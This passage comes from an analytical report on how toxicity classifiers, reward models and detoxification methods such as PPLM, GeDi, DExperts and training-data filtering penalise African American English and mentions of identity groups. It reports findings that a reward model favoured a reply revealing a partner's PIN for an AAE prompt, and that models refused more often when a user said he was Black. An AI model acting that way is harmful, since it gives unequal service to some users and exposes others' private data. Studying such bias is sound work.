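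These figures can't rule out that the AAE tweets really were ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only what raters knew about them. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets:

| What raters saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the rater |
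|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect significantly lowered their ratings of whether it could offend anyone, but not of whether it offended them personally. Telling them the author's likely race lowered both. The tweets were identical, so the change must have come from how raters judged them. However, the instructions also told raters that some words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some raters may have followed that hint or tried not to seem prejudiced. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that labels depend on context, but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity with AAE caused the original labels.

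Prejudice among raters may be another cause, and telling them about the dialect might not remove it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a later study by Sap and others in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

Perspective showed a similar pattern when Sap and colleagues tested it in 2018. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, at 95%. Its scores correlated with resemblance to AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled sets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Perspective may penalize particular words that are rare in ordinary tweets much more than the dialect as a whole.

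Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested how much depends on particular words. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in reference English. In a second test they compared only tweets that contained an in-group form of a racial slur, which was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets. The table has results from four of the datasets, with ratios above 1 meaning that the classifier applied the label to AAE more often:

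| Label | AAE tweets | Reference English tweets | Ratio | Ratio among tweets with the slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Much of the gap disappears when both groups' tweets contain the same slur, so a few common words probably account for a lot of it. The rest could come from other features of AAE or from real differences in content. Davidson and colleagues had no labels showing which of these tweets were abusive, so they couldn't separate the two.

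The method of collecting tweets adds sampling bias to the annotation bias. For the 2017 set, researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in everyday AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets, many of them containing words that raters found offensive. Choosing raters more carefully may not be enough to remove the bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled another of the five datasets, and the classifier trained on it still marked AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as reference English ones.

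Both studies identified AAE with the same word-based model. If that model relies on words that raters tend to dislike, it will exaggerate the gap. Sap and colleagues partly checked this with tweets from 4,132 survey participants, most of whom were white or African American and had stated their race. Their 2017 classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. When they compared tweets by estimated dialect instead, it was more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. The gap therefore remains without the dialect model but is smaller, perhaps because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE.

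### Newer classifiers and reward models

More recent toxicity classifiers still score AAE as more toxic. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for reference English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

Reward models could have a similar bias. They help to train current chatbots by scoring possible replies, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of replies, so raters' attitudes to dialect can affect them too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts that each had a better and a worse reply, first in reference English and then with the text converted to AAE by a set of rules. All 17 models picked the better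 reply less often in AAE. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also tended to score replies in reference English above the same replies in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, most of them from the same set of tweets as Xu and colleagues' dialect data. Six models scored the reference English version significantly higher, nine scored the AAE version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Both tests have limitations, because conversion rules can produce AAE that nobody would write, and the human-written texts lacked the prompts that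 reward models normally need. There is reasonable evidence that reward models judge AAE less accurately, but only weak evidence that they score AAE lower when it is written as people actually write it.

Emotion classifiers have a larger gap. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only African American speakers of AAE judged the tweets with many AAE features. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake much less often overall, but still made it 2.8 times as often on AAE.

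Dorn and colleagues address the main weakness of the earlier studies by having speakers of the dialect decide what counted as an error, but only three took part. These three generally saw more anger in the tweets than the other annotators did, so the models' false positives can't simply come from outsiders' readings of anger. The measure of AAE also counted a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass", so the AAE group had more profanity partly by definition. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or more, a low threshold, and the gap might look different with a higher one.

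Bias against dialect and bias against identity words don't always occur together. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the instruction was in an imitation of AAE. This fits the idea that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words. However, every AAE prompt had the same opening, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the low refusal rate may be due to that opening rather than to AAE in general.

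### Why classifiers can't simply ignore identity words

Correcting this bias by making a classifier treat all identity words alike causes other errors, because some of these words are toxic in some uses. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is often an insult, unlike "That's so straight". A classifier that has to score the two equally will either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence.

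The researchers tried several versions of this correction. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, but that score was 61%, so both now counted as toxic. A better method penalized the classifier during training for changing its score when one identity word replaced another. Both sentences then scored 14%, and the classifier's overall performance stayed about the same. But on comments with identity words, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One researcher judged that the toxicity of 27 of the 83 depended on which group the comment named, so the objection explains about a third of these misses.

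Sabadin and colleagues make a similar point about dialect. A moderation system that becomes less sensitive to AAE will flag fewer harmless posts, but it will also give AAE speakers less protection from real abuse.

Both objections are strongest against corrections that ignore context. Dixon and colleagues instead added harmless examples and kept the abusive ones, so a classifier could learn how the uses differ. In their artificial sentences, the rate of missed abuse did not become more uneven across identity terms.

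Steering methods have less context than moderation classifiers. A moderation classifier can score the full sentence "He told them he was gay and they were happy for him", but GeDi and DExperts have to set the probability of "gay" when the text so far is only "He told them he was".

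## What PPLM and GeDi did to African American English and identity mentions

If steering reproduces the errors in its training labels, it should damage harmless AAE and identity mentions more than other harmless text. Xu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium and found a large extra loss on identity mentions. The extra loss on AAE was small at the settings behind their main figures but enormous when they steered more strongly.

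The researchers compared PPLM, GeDi and output filtering with domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), a form of fine-tuning that trains GPT-2 further on nontoxic comments. All four methods used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that Jigsaw released with toxicity labels from crowdworkers. They dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of its raters had called toxic. This removes comments on which raters disagreed, but a harmless comment in African American English stays in the data, labeled toxic, if most raters misread it.

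The published code for *detoxifying lms* runs the official implementations of PPLM and GeDi, so reimplementation errors are unlikely to have caused the results.

### The test tweets

The AAE tweets and their reference versions come from 2,019 pairs that Groenwold and colleagues built. They began with tweets of at least 15 words that a statistical model of word use rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE, and paid US crowdworkers to rewrite each one in reference English. AAE speakers then checked 156 of the pairs. Native speakers judged that the two versions had the same intent in 90% of these pairs, and people who switch between the two varieties judged that they did in 95%.

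The pairs match well in meaning but less well in form. Under the instructions, the crowdworkers had to add proper punctuation and capitals, remove emoticons, spell out abbreviations such as "lol", and replace an in-group slur while leaving other swear words alone. In the worked example, "hubby" becomes "my husband" and a sad face disappears, although neither is a feature of AAE.

Xu and colleagues scored the pairs with Perspective to separate toxic from nontoxic. The nontoxic reference tweets were the baseline, and their AAE counterparts were the AAE test set. The researchers used the toxic reference tweets to check whether the methods penalised toxic text as intended. The identity test set was a random sample of 1,000 nontoxic tweets that matched the researchers' word list.

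### Perplexity at the main settings

Each treated model scored these existing tweets without writing anything itself. The results were:

| Perplexity on | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontoxic reference tweets | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Nontoxic AAE tweets | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Nontoxic identity tweets | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |
| Toxic reference tweets | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |

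Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity rose disproportionately for both AAE and identity mentions. For AAE, that depends on whether the rise is measured in absolute terms or relative to GPT-2's original perplexity, which was already three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the reference tweets. DAPT raised perplexity by 347 on the AAE tweets and by 94 on the reference tweets, so the rise was 3.7 times as large for AAE. It was 3.3 times as large under PPLM and 4.1 times under GeDi.

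These are the excess losses that follow, all measured against the nontoxic reference tweets:

| Excess loss on | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontoxic AAE tweets | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Nontoxic identity tweets | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Toxic reference tweets | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

(The 0.72 given earlier for PPLM on identity tweets came from the rounded factors 4.3 and 2.1.)

Under PPLM, the typical AAE token lost only about 3% more of its probability than the typical reference token, compared with about 10% more under DAPT and GeDi. The probability of a 25-token AAE tweet would therefore fall by an extra factor of 13 or 14 under DAPT or GeDi, relative to a reference tweet of the same length, and by an extra factor of about two under PPLM. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say how many of the pairs were nontoxic, so the PPLM figure is hard to distinguish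 from zero. The DAPT and GeDi figures are more believable, partly because Welbl and colleagues also found a larger loss on AAE than on reference English.

The identity result is much stronger. Under PPLM and GeDi, the typical token in an identity tweet lost about half its probability on top of the general loss. The gap is large in both absolute and relative perplexity.

Xu and colleagues take the sharp rise in perplexity on toxic tweets as evidence that the methods work, but PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.3 on toxic reference tweets and 2.1 on nontoxic ones. It made GPT-2 worse on nearly all the tweets by about the same amount, which fits with its edits starting out equally large for harmless and abusive text. The exception was harmless identity tweets, where perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3. GeDi did separate toxic from nontoxic reference tweets, with an excess loss of 0.63, but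 its excess loss on harmless identity tweets was slightly higher. Under all three methods, perplexity rose at least as sharply on harmless tweets mentioning a minority group as on toxic tweets in reference English.

### Turning up the strength

The GeDi results above use a steering strength (ω) of 0.3, far below the default of 30. Xu and colleagues also tried a range of strengths up to about 5 and recorded the ratio of AAE perplexity to reference perplexity at each. The table also gives the excess loss that follows from each ratio:

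| | No steering | → | → | → | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE perplexity / reference perplexity | 3.1 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 25.9 | 384.5 |
| Excess loss on AAE | 0 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 2.12 | 4.82 |

At the strongest setting, the typical AAE token became about 124 times less likely relative to the typical reference token, compared with 1.1 times at ω = 0.3.

GeDi's formula explains why the damage accelerates. Write P(v) for the base model's probability of a token v, and q(v) for the guide's estimate that the text will be nontoxic if v comes next. The loss on the token x that a person actually wrote is

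loss(ω) = −ln P(x) − ω ln q(x) + ln Σ P(v) q(v)^ω

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The rate at which this grows with ω is

(average of ln q over the steered probabilities) − ln q(x)

When ω is close to zero, the average is taken over the words GPT-2 already expected, and steering barely lowers the probability of a word with a middling q. As ω rises, the steered probabilities shift towards the words with the highest q, which raises the average. The middling word is then well below average, and each further increase in ω reduces its probability by a larger proportion than the last. A weak link between a dialect word and toxicity can therefore have almost no effect on the word's probability at ω = 0.3 but reduce it drastically at ω = 5.

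Xu and colleagues report that the gap also widened with strength for the other methods, but they plot it only for GeDi. They plot only the ratio, so it isn't clear how badly the strongest setting damaged reference English. A developer could plausibly choose that setting, since it is still about six times weaker than GeDi's default. GeDi's developers got readable text at the default because a model that is writing can stick to the words its guide makes more likely, and doesn't have to assign a reasonable probability to anyone else's words. A model can therefore write acceptable reference English at a setting where it is practically incapable of writing AAE.

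### What crowdworkers preferred

To evaluate the text the models generated, Xu and colleagues cut 50 AAE tweets and 50 reference tweets in half and had the models add 30 tokens to each first half. Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each example. They saw the prompt with two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and the other from one of the four treated models, chosen at random. They picked the better continuation on toxicity, topicality, fluency and style.

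All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality. More than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi less topical than plain GPT-2, and every method except DAPT scored lower than GPT-2 on fluency. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in AAE. The difference was largest for topicality, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation half as often on AAE prompts as on reference prompts.

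Like excess loss, this comparison leaves out any weakness that GPT-2 already had. GeDi lost to GPT-2 on AAE prompts, where GPT-2 itself was already considerably weaker than on reference English. Groenwold and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the quality of unsteered GPT-2's continuations of the paired tweets. The reference English continuation was favoured in 54.5% of the judgments and the AAE one in 32.8%, with the rest tied.

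GeDi's human evaluation results look much worse than an excess loss of 0.10 would suggest, possibly because the evaluated text was generated with stronger steering. Xu and colleagues lowered ω for the perplexity tests but otherwise kept the published settings, so GeDi's continuations were presumably generated at the default ω of 30.

The study is small, though, with at most 150 votes per method and dialect (50 prompts with three judgments each). Suppose GeDi won 20% of 150 topicality votes on reference prompts and 10% of 150 on AAE prompts. That difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be reasonable evidence if the votes were independent, but the three votes on each prompt are not. And if "a randomly selected method" means that each prompt tested only one of the four methods, there were about 38 votes on each side, and the same difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, which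 could easily be chance. The consistency across methods and measures is more persuasive than any one comparison.

Xu and colleagues don't report whether any of the crowdworkers knew AAE, and none of the worked examples in the instructions was in AAE. As a result, the topicality ratings probably understate how far GeDi fell behind plain GPT-2. A rater who can't follow a prompt may guess, which pulls the votes towards an even split. A rater who dislikes AAE would mark down whichever continuation kept more of the dialect, which would usually be GPT-2's. For style, a rater who doesn't know the grammar of AAE can't reliably judge whether a continuation preserves it.

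The content of the prompts is a bigger problem. Some of them were toxic, and the most natural continuation of a toxic prompt is often toxic, so a method that avoids abuse will tend to change the subject. If the AAE prompts contained more slurs or sexual content than the reference prompts, some of the topicality gap comes from that and not from dialect. The rewriting certainly removed one common slur from the reference versions. It is also unclear whether the 50 AAE prompts and the 50 reference prompts came from the same pairs.

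### Whether biased labels are the cause

Xu and colleagues blame the gaps on spurious correlations in the labelled comments, which all four methods depend on. They tested several methods to show that the problem isn't limited to one. Their argument is plausible but indirect, because they didn't measure how often the Civil Comments raters had labelled harmless AAE or identity mentions as toxic, and they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels to see whether the gaps closed.

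One rival explanation is the move from comments to tweets, to which the researchers attribute part of the loss on nontoxic reference tweets. AAE tweets are probably less like the training comments than the tidied reference versions are. DAPT pulls GPT-2 towards those comments, so it could make AAE harder to predict even if every label were right. The excess loss of 0.11 is small enough that this shift could explain all of it.

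The identity result is harder to explain this way. The AAE tweets were also spontaneous writing from Twitter, and they were harder for GPT-2 to predict than the identity tweets even before steering (193 against 129). But under PPLM the excess loss was 0.03 on AAE and 0.70 on identity tweets. If PPLM did more damage to informal or difficult text in general, the excess loss should have been larger on AAE.

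The penalty could still come from the subject matter, because many of the identity tweets may be about politics or religion, which a classifier could associate with toxicity whatever group is involved. The experiment has no matched tweets to test this. Its word list includes "muslim" and "gay" but not "Christian" or "straight", so it also can't distinguish a penalty on minority groups from a penalty on mentioning any group. The very different scores for "Muslim" and "Christian" in Garg and colleagues' test favour a penalty on minority groups.

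Using Perspective to choose the "nontoxic" tweets could bias the results in either direction. Since Perspective overestimates the toxicity of identity words, it probably excluded some harmless tweets that the steering methods would have penalised heavily, so the true harm would be greater than the measured harm. But Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective also systematically misses implicit hate speech. Some of the 1,000 identity tweets may therefore have been hostile, and making those less likely would have been the right result.

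The interpretation of the AAE result depends largely on how the researchers applied the scores, which their description doesn't specify. If both tweets in a pair had to score low, the selection removed the AAE tweets most likely to trigger steering, and the excess loss of about 0.1 is an underestimate. If only the reference version had to score low, the AAE set kept tweets with the in-group slur that crowdworkers had replaced in the reference version. That word could then account for much of the excess loss, with AAE grammar contributing very little.

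Researchers can no longer repeat the selection exactly, since Perspective has changed and Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but the 2021 version's scores can't be recovered from their snapshot. Anyone who wants to check the result will have to choose the nontoxic tweets another way, preferably with human raters who know AAE.

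A separate study, *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022), found a similar loss of identity mentions when it counted how often GPT-2 Large used a word from the same identity list. After highly toxic prompts, 0.151% of the model's continuations contained one, and PPLM cut this to 0.048%. The team also tested its own method, which needs no labelled comments. They fed toxic prompts to GPT-2, fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on the resulting text, and then steered the original model away from the words that the smaller one tended to produce. This also cut the rate, to 0.082%, which complicates the label explanation.

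Identity mentions can disappear even when no rater has mislabelled a comment. GPT-2 used the listed words about five times as often after toxic prompts as after ordinary story prompts (0.151% against 0.030%), and the toxic copy could have learned the association from that difference. This sampling bias arises without human annotators, and better labelling would not remove it. Perspective's mistakes could still have contributed, since the team chose the toxic prompts by their Perspective scores.

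These percentages represent very few continuations. The team used 5,000 prompts of each kind, and 0.151% of 5,000 is about eight. Some of the lost mentions may also have been abusive, and steering is meant to remove those. PPLM's text was very repetitive in this study, with its word diversity score falling from 62 to 19, and repetitive text is less likely to include any particular word. The finding agrees with the perplexity results but is only weak additional evidence for them.

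A better test of the causal claim would be to change how a method scores words and see whether the gap shrinks. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *CFL*. For each word, they took sentences containing it, replaced it with plausible alternatives, and averaged the change in a classifier's score. One of their examples is an insult calling people of one gender stupid. Replacing "stupid" lowers the toxicity score by 0.87, while replacing the word for the gender lowers it by only 0.04. A word that often appears in abuse but doesn't cause the high score therefore gets a low value. On their three scales (abuse, hate and offense), "Muslim" scored at most 0.07 and "Black" at most 0.05.

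They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta, to avoid high-scoring words. On sentences about protected groups, the loss rose less than it had in the detoxified models of Welbl and colleagues, as one would expect if spurious correlations cause the gap. But the method was also fairly weak. With OPT, the share of nontoxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.237 to 0.120, but for toxic prompts it stayed at 0.966. A method that changes a model less will usually do less damage, so a fair comparison would need models with equal reductions in toxicity. The comparison also leaves out any rise in loss on ordinary text, and it concerns fine-tuning, not steering.

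The evidence that biased training data is the cause is good for identity mentions, where the effect is large and the main rival explanation fits poorly. It is weak for AAE at low steering strength, because untidy spelling, one slur and the move to Twitter could each produce an excess loss of 0.1. The steep rise in excess loss with GeDi's strength is better evidence that the guide associates something in the AAE tweets with toxicity, but that could be grammar, spelling or a few particular words.

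### Harms to speakers and groups

Xu and colleagues call the pressure on AAE speakers to switch to reference English a microaggression, a slight that does psychological harm. They also worry that people whose identity a system avoids mentioning may come to see that identity as shameful themselves, with long-term effects on their health. A model that writes only reference English can reinforce the belief that AAE is bad English, and it can encourage people in technology companies to assume that AAE speakers are not customers who matter.

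The experiments give stronger evidence for some methods than for others that treated models struggle to understand AAE, not just to write it. DAPT changes GPT-2's weights and PPLM changes its internal states, so either could affect how the model processes a prompt. GeDi changes neither, so GPT-2 processes an AAE prompt as it did before, and only the choice of words in the reply gets worse. This difference will hardly matter to someone who asks a question in AAE and gets an answer about something else, but it should matter to developers, because they can undo GeDi's damage by lowering ω or switching the steering off.

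Xu and colleagues expect similar harms from methods that control other properties of text, though they did not test this. Sentiment datasets, for example, also contain racial bias, so steering a model towards positive sentiment could change which groups it writes about.

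## What tests of filtering and DExperts found

Two other teams looked for unequal harms from methods that Xu and colleagues had left out or tested only lightly. One worked mainly on filtering, and the other included DExperts. Both found gaps between groups, but neither measured how DExperts affects a model's predictions of text written by AAE speakers.

### Filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their three training filters used Perspective cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of C4's documents. They also tried output filtering and PPLM, but they gave only upper limits for output filtering's effect on different groups and did not measure PPLM's. Their main results for different groups therefore come from filtering the training data, not from decoding-time steering.

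To compare topics, they used Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent. To compare dialects, they used tweets that a statistical model had rated more than 80% likely to be in AAE or in reference English. For each group they subtracted the unfiltered model's loss from the filtered model's loss.

Filtering raised the loss on every group, but by different amounts:

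- **Gender:** The unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss more on text about women.
- **Ethnicity:** The loss rose less on text about European Americans than on text about the other three groups. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), and its loss rose the most.
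- **Dialect:** The loss rose more on AAE tweets than on reference tweets, widening the gap that already existed before filtering (5.53 against 4.77).

The ethnicity result rules out the simple explanation that any damage to a model most affects text it already predicts badly. The topic sentences come from an edited encyclopedia, so untidy spelling can't explain the gaps there, though it might for tweets.

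A shortage of training text probably didn't cause the gaps either. Every version trained on 76.8 million sequences (300,000 steps of 256 sequences), and the strictest filter still left 78 million documents. The filtered models therefore probably trained on about as much text as the unfiltered one, with little repetition, so the gaps come from which documents the filter removed.

The thresholds were much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderation. AAE tweets in their data averaged 0.36 on Perspective, and reference tweets averaged 0.26. Both averages are above the most lenient threshold, so filters like these would probably remove a lot of informal writing in either variety, and more in AAE.

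### The word "gay" in high-scoring output

The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5. The share of high-scoring outputs containing "muslim" was 3.9% for the unfiltered model and 11.7% for the filtered one.

Filtering removed much of the output that scored high for other reasons, so the share of high-scoring outputs with "gay" could rise even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often. If the number of these outputs had stayed the same while the total number of high-scoring outputs fell by a factor of 7.4, their share would have risen from 4.1% to 30.2%.

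The figure shows that Perspective's errors matter more as a model becomes less toxic. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear. A developer who kept optimising for a lower Perspective score would increasingly get it by removing mentions of gay people.

### What human raters found

Human raters saw little loss of quality. For each method, at least three people judged each of 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With the strictest training filter, the grammar score stayed at 0.98, comprehensibility fell from 0.98 to 0.97, and consistency with the prompt's style and topic fell from 0.92 to 0.90. PPLM scored 0.96 for consistency, higher than the unfiltered model, but the researchers had discarded its most repetitive continuations before the raters saw them.

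Given these ratings, it is hard to argue that detoxification ruins a model's writing in general. They provide little evidence about AAE, because the prompts came from ordinary web pages and the scores are not broken down by group.

A separate test used AAE and reference tweets as prompts, with 100 rated continuations in each setting:

| Toxicity of the continuations | AAE prompts | Reference prompts |
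|---|---|---|
| Human score, unfiltered model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human score, strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Perspective, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |

(The human score is roughly the share of ratings that were "toxic" or "very toxic". The Perspective figure is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25.)

Detoxification therefore seems to have reduced toxicity at least as much for AAE prompts as for reference prompts. The human result alone is only suggestive, because the fall from 0.11 to 0.02, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03, is a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The raters also had no guidance on dialect, so if some of them mistook harmless AAE for abuse, part of the fall could come from the filtered model writing less AAE. But the Perspective figure also fell steeply, and it would be surprising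 if none of the improvement were real.

### Why output filtering looks harmless

The small upper limit on how much an output filter can raise the loss, introduced earlier, comes from a short piece of algebra. Suppose a filter draws a draft from the model, accepts or rejects it, and draws again until it accepts one. Let p(x) be the model's probability of writing the text x, and let c(x) be the filter's chance of accepting it. The probability that a reader receives x is

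p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all drafts that the filter accepts. Suppose also that the filter accepts even its least favoured texts with probability ε. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε · p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the limit:

rise in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

With ε at 1% and a text of 20 tokens, the limit is 4.61 / 20, or 0.23. If a model mentions women in one draft in ten, and a filter accepts only 1% of those drafts and all of the others, women appear in about one in 900 filtered texts. Yet the excess loss on a 20-token text about women is only 0.23, about a third of what PPLM and GeDi caused on identity tweets in Xu and colleagues' study. On a 100-token text it would be 0.05.

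The filter acts once per text, so its single penalty is averaged over all the tokens. Making the filter much harsher has little effect because the limit depends on the logarithm of ε. Cutting the acceptance rate from one text in 10,000 to one in 100 million only doubles the limit.

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits for a filter that picks the best of four drafts. The limits ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 across the gender and ethnic groups, with 0.13 for women and 0.12 for men. The researchers give these small, similar figures as an example of what loss may not reflect, since a very biased filter could have produced them.

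The loss gaps they found after training-data filtering are good evidence of bias, but they may also understate it. If a new model were trained on text from an output-filtered model and copied that model perfectly, it would inherit the filter's bias along with the small loss gaps.

### Swapping gender words under DExperts

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, tested whether detoxification affects text about men and women differently. They took 175 prompts with gendered words from RealToxicityPrompts and swapped the gender in each to make a second version. They had GPT-2 Large continue both versions, with and without each detoxification method, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They also tested their own method, UDDIA, with and without a term meant to reduce gender bias.

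| Method | Perplexity gap between versions | Average perplexity | Gap as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 5.50 | 24.57 | 22% |
| PPLM | 10.46 | 34.95 | 30% |
| DExperts | 6.26 | 30.82 | 20% |
| UDDIA, no debiasing term | 2.84 | 22.84 | 12% |
| UDDIA, with debiasing term | 3.10 | 22.72 | 14% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxification widens the gap between groups. With PPLM, the gap grew both in absolute terms and relative to the average. With DExperts, it grew by 0.76 points but shrank slightly relative to the average, because DExperts made all the text less predictable.

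The gap is reported without a sign, so it doesn't show whether men or women got the worse text. It may also be mostly noise. In a similar table for dialect, the gap for plain GPT-2 is 44.46, although the two average perplexities differ by only 33.59. This would happen if the researchers averaged the absolute differences between paired prompts, so that differences in opposite directions didn't cancel. Calculated that way, the gap would be above zero even for a perfectly fair model, because words are sampled at random, and it would grow as the output became more erratic. PPLM's output can be very erratic. Liu and colleagues traced its high average perplexity in their sentiment tests to occasional continuations with extreme values.

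The swaps were imperfect. The published word list pairs "she" with "he" and "nun" with "priest", but it has no entry for "her", "his" or "him". A prompt like "she lost her keys" would therefore become "he lost her keys", which changes whose keys they are as well as the gender of the person who lost them.

### How UDDIA works

UDDIA edits the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its calculations and have nothing to do with social bias. It restores the original values before each new token, so the lasting weights stay as they were. For each token, it

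1. lets the model make its normal prediction;
2. calculates a penalty for toxicity, using PPLM's classifier, and a smaller penalty for gender bias;
3. adjusts the bias terms in the upper layers by one step to lower the total penalty;
4. predicts again and picks the token.

The gender penalty is the mutual information between the next token x and gender a, which measures how much the choice of token reveals about gender:

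I(x; a) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ p(a | x) · ln [p(a | x) / p(a)]

The penalty is zero when every likely token fits both genders equally well. UDDIA estimates p(a | x) by comparing the token's embedding (its vector in the model) with a "male" and a "female" direction, both derived from lists of gendered words. If "nurse" has a similarity of 0.3 to the female direction and 0.1 to the male one, UDDIA divides these by 0.1 and applies softmax, which gives "female" a probability of 88%. The inner sum for "nurse" is then 0.33, so the penalty falls if the model makes "nurse" less likely and a neutral word more likely. Another term accounts for the preceding text.

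After writing a whole continuation, UDDIA checks its perplexity under the original model. If the perplexity is above a threshold, such as 30, UDDIA starts again and adjusts fewer layers. On GPT-2 Large, it first adjusts the top 18 of the 36 layers, then three fewer on each retry. If no attempt passes, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity. Yang and colleagues call this step "redo".

Redo, rather than the debiasing term, probably narrowed the gender gap in perplexity. It caps the perplexity of all continuations, which limits how much the two versions of a prompt can differ, and the gap was slightly smaller without the debiasing term (2.84) than with it (3.10). In a separate test of the version without that term, turning redo off raised average perplexity from 22.40 to 47.08. The debiasing term seems to have reduced the gap in toxicity between the two versions, which fell from 24.6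 to 15.4 percentage points when the researchers added it.

Because UDDIA selects text for low perplexity, perplexity is a weak test of its fluency. Its text was more predictable than unsteered GPT-2's. However, three human raters gave the UDDIA version without the debiasing term 3.77 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.86 for GPT-2 and 3.71 for DExperts. UDDIA also uses the same classifier as PPLM, so it is unclear whether less biased toxicity labels would help. The gender test covered only men and women, and no one checked whether the continuations stayed on the subject of the prompt.

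### DExperts on AAE prompts

An appendix to the same paper has the most direct evidence on DExperts and dialect. Yang and colleagues used all 2,019 tweet pairs from Groenwold and colleagues as prompts and generated 25 continuations for each tweet. As before, DAPT refers to fine-tuning on nontoxic text, and the toxicity columns use the same Perspective measure.

| Method | Perplexity, reference prompts | Perplexity, AAE prompts | Toxicity, reference prompts | Toxicity, AAE prompts |
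|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 26.63 | 60.22 | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| DAPT | 38.19 | 51.41 | 40.8% | 48.9% |
| DExperts | 33.78 | 73.09 | 18.2% | 29.8% |
| UDDIA, no debiasing term | 22.58 | 28.22 | 21.1% | 33.1% |
| UDDIA, with debiasing term | 22.55 | 47.00 | 10.2% | 23.9% |

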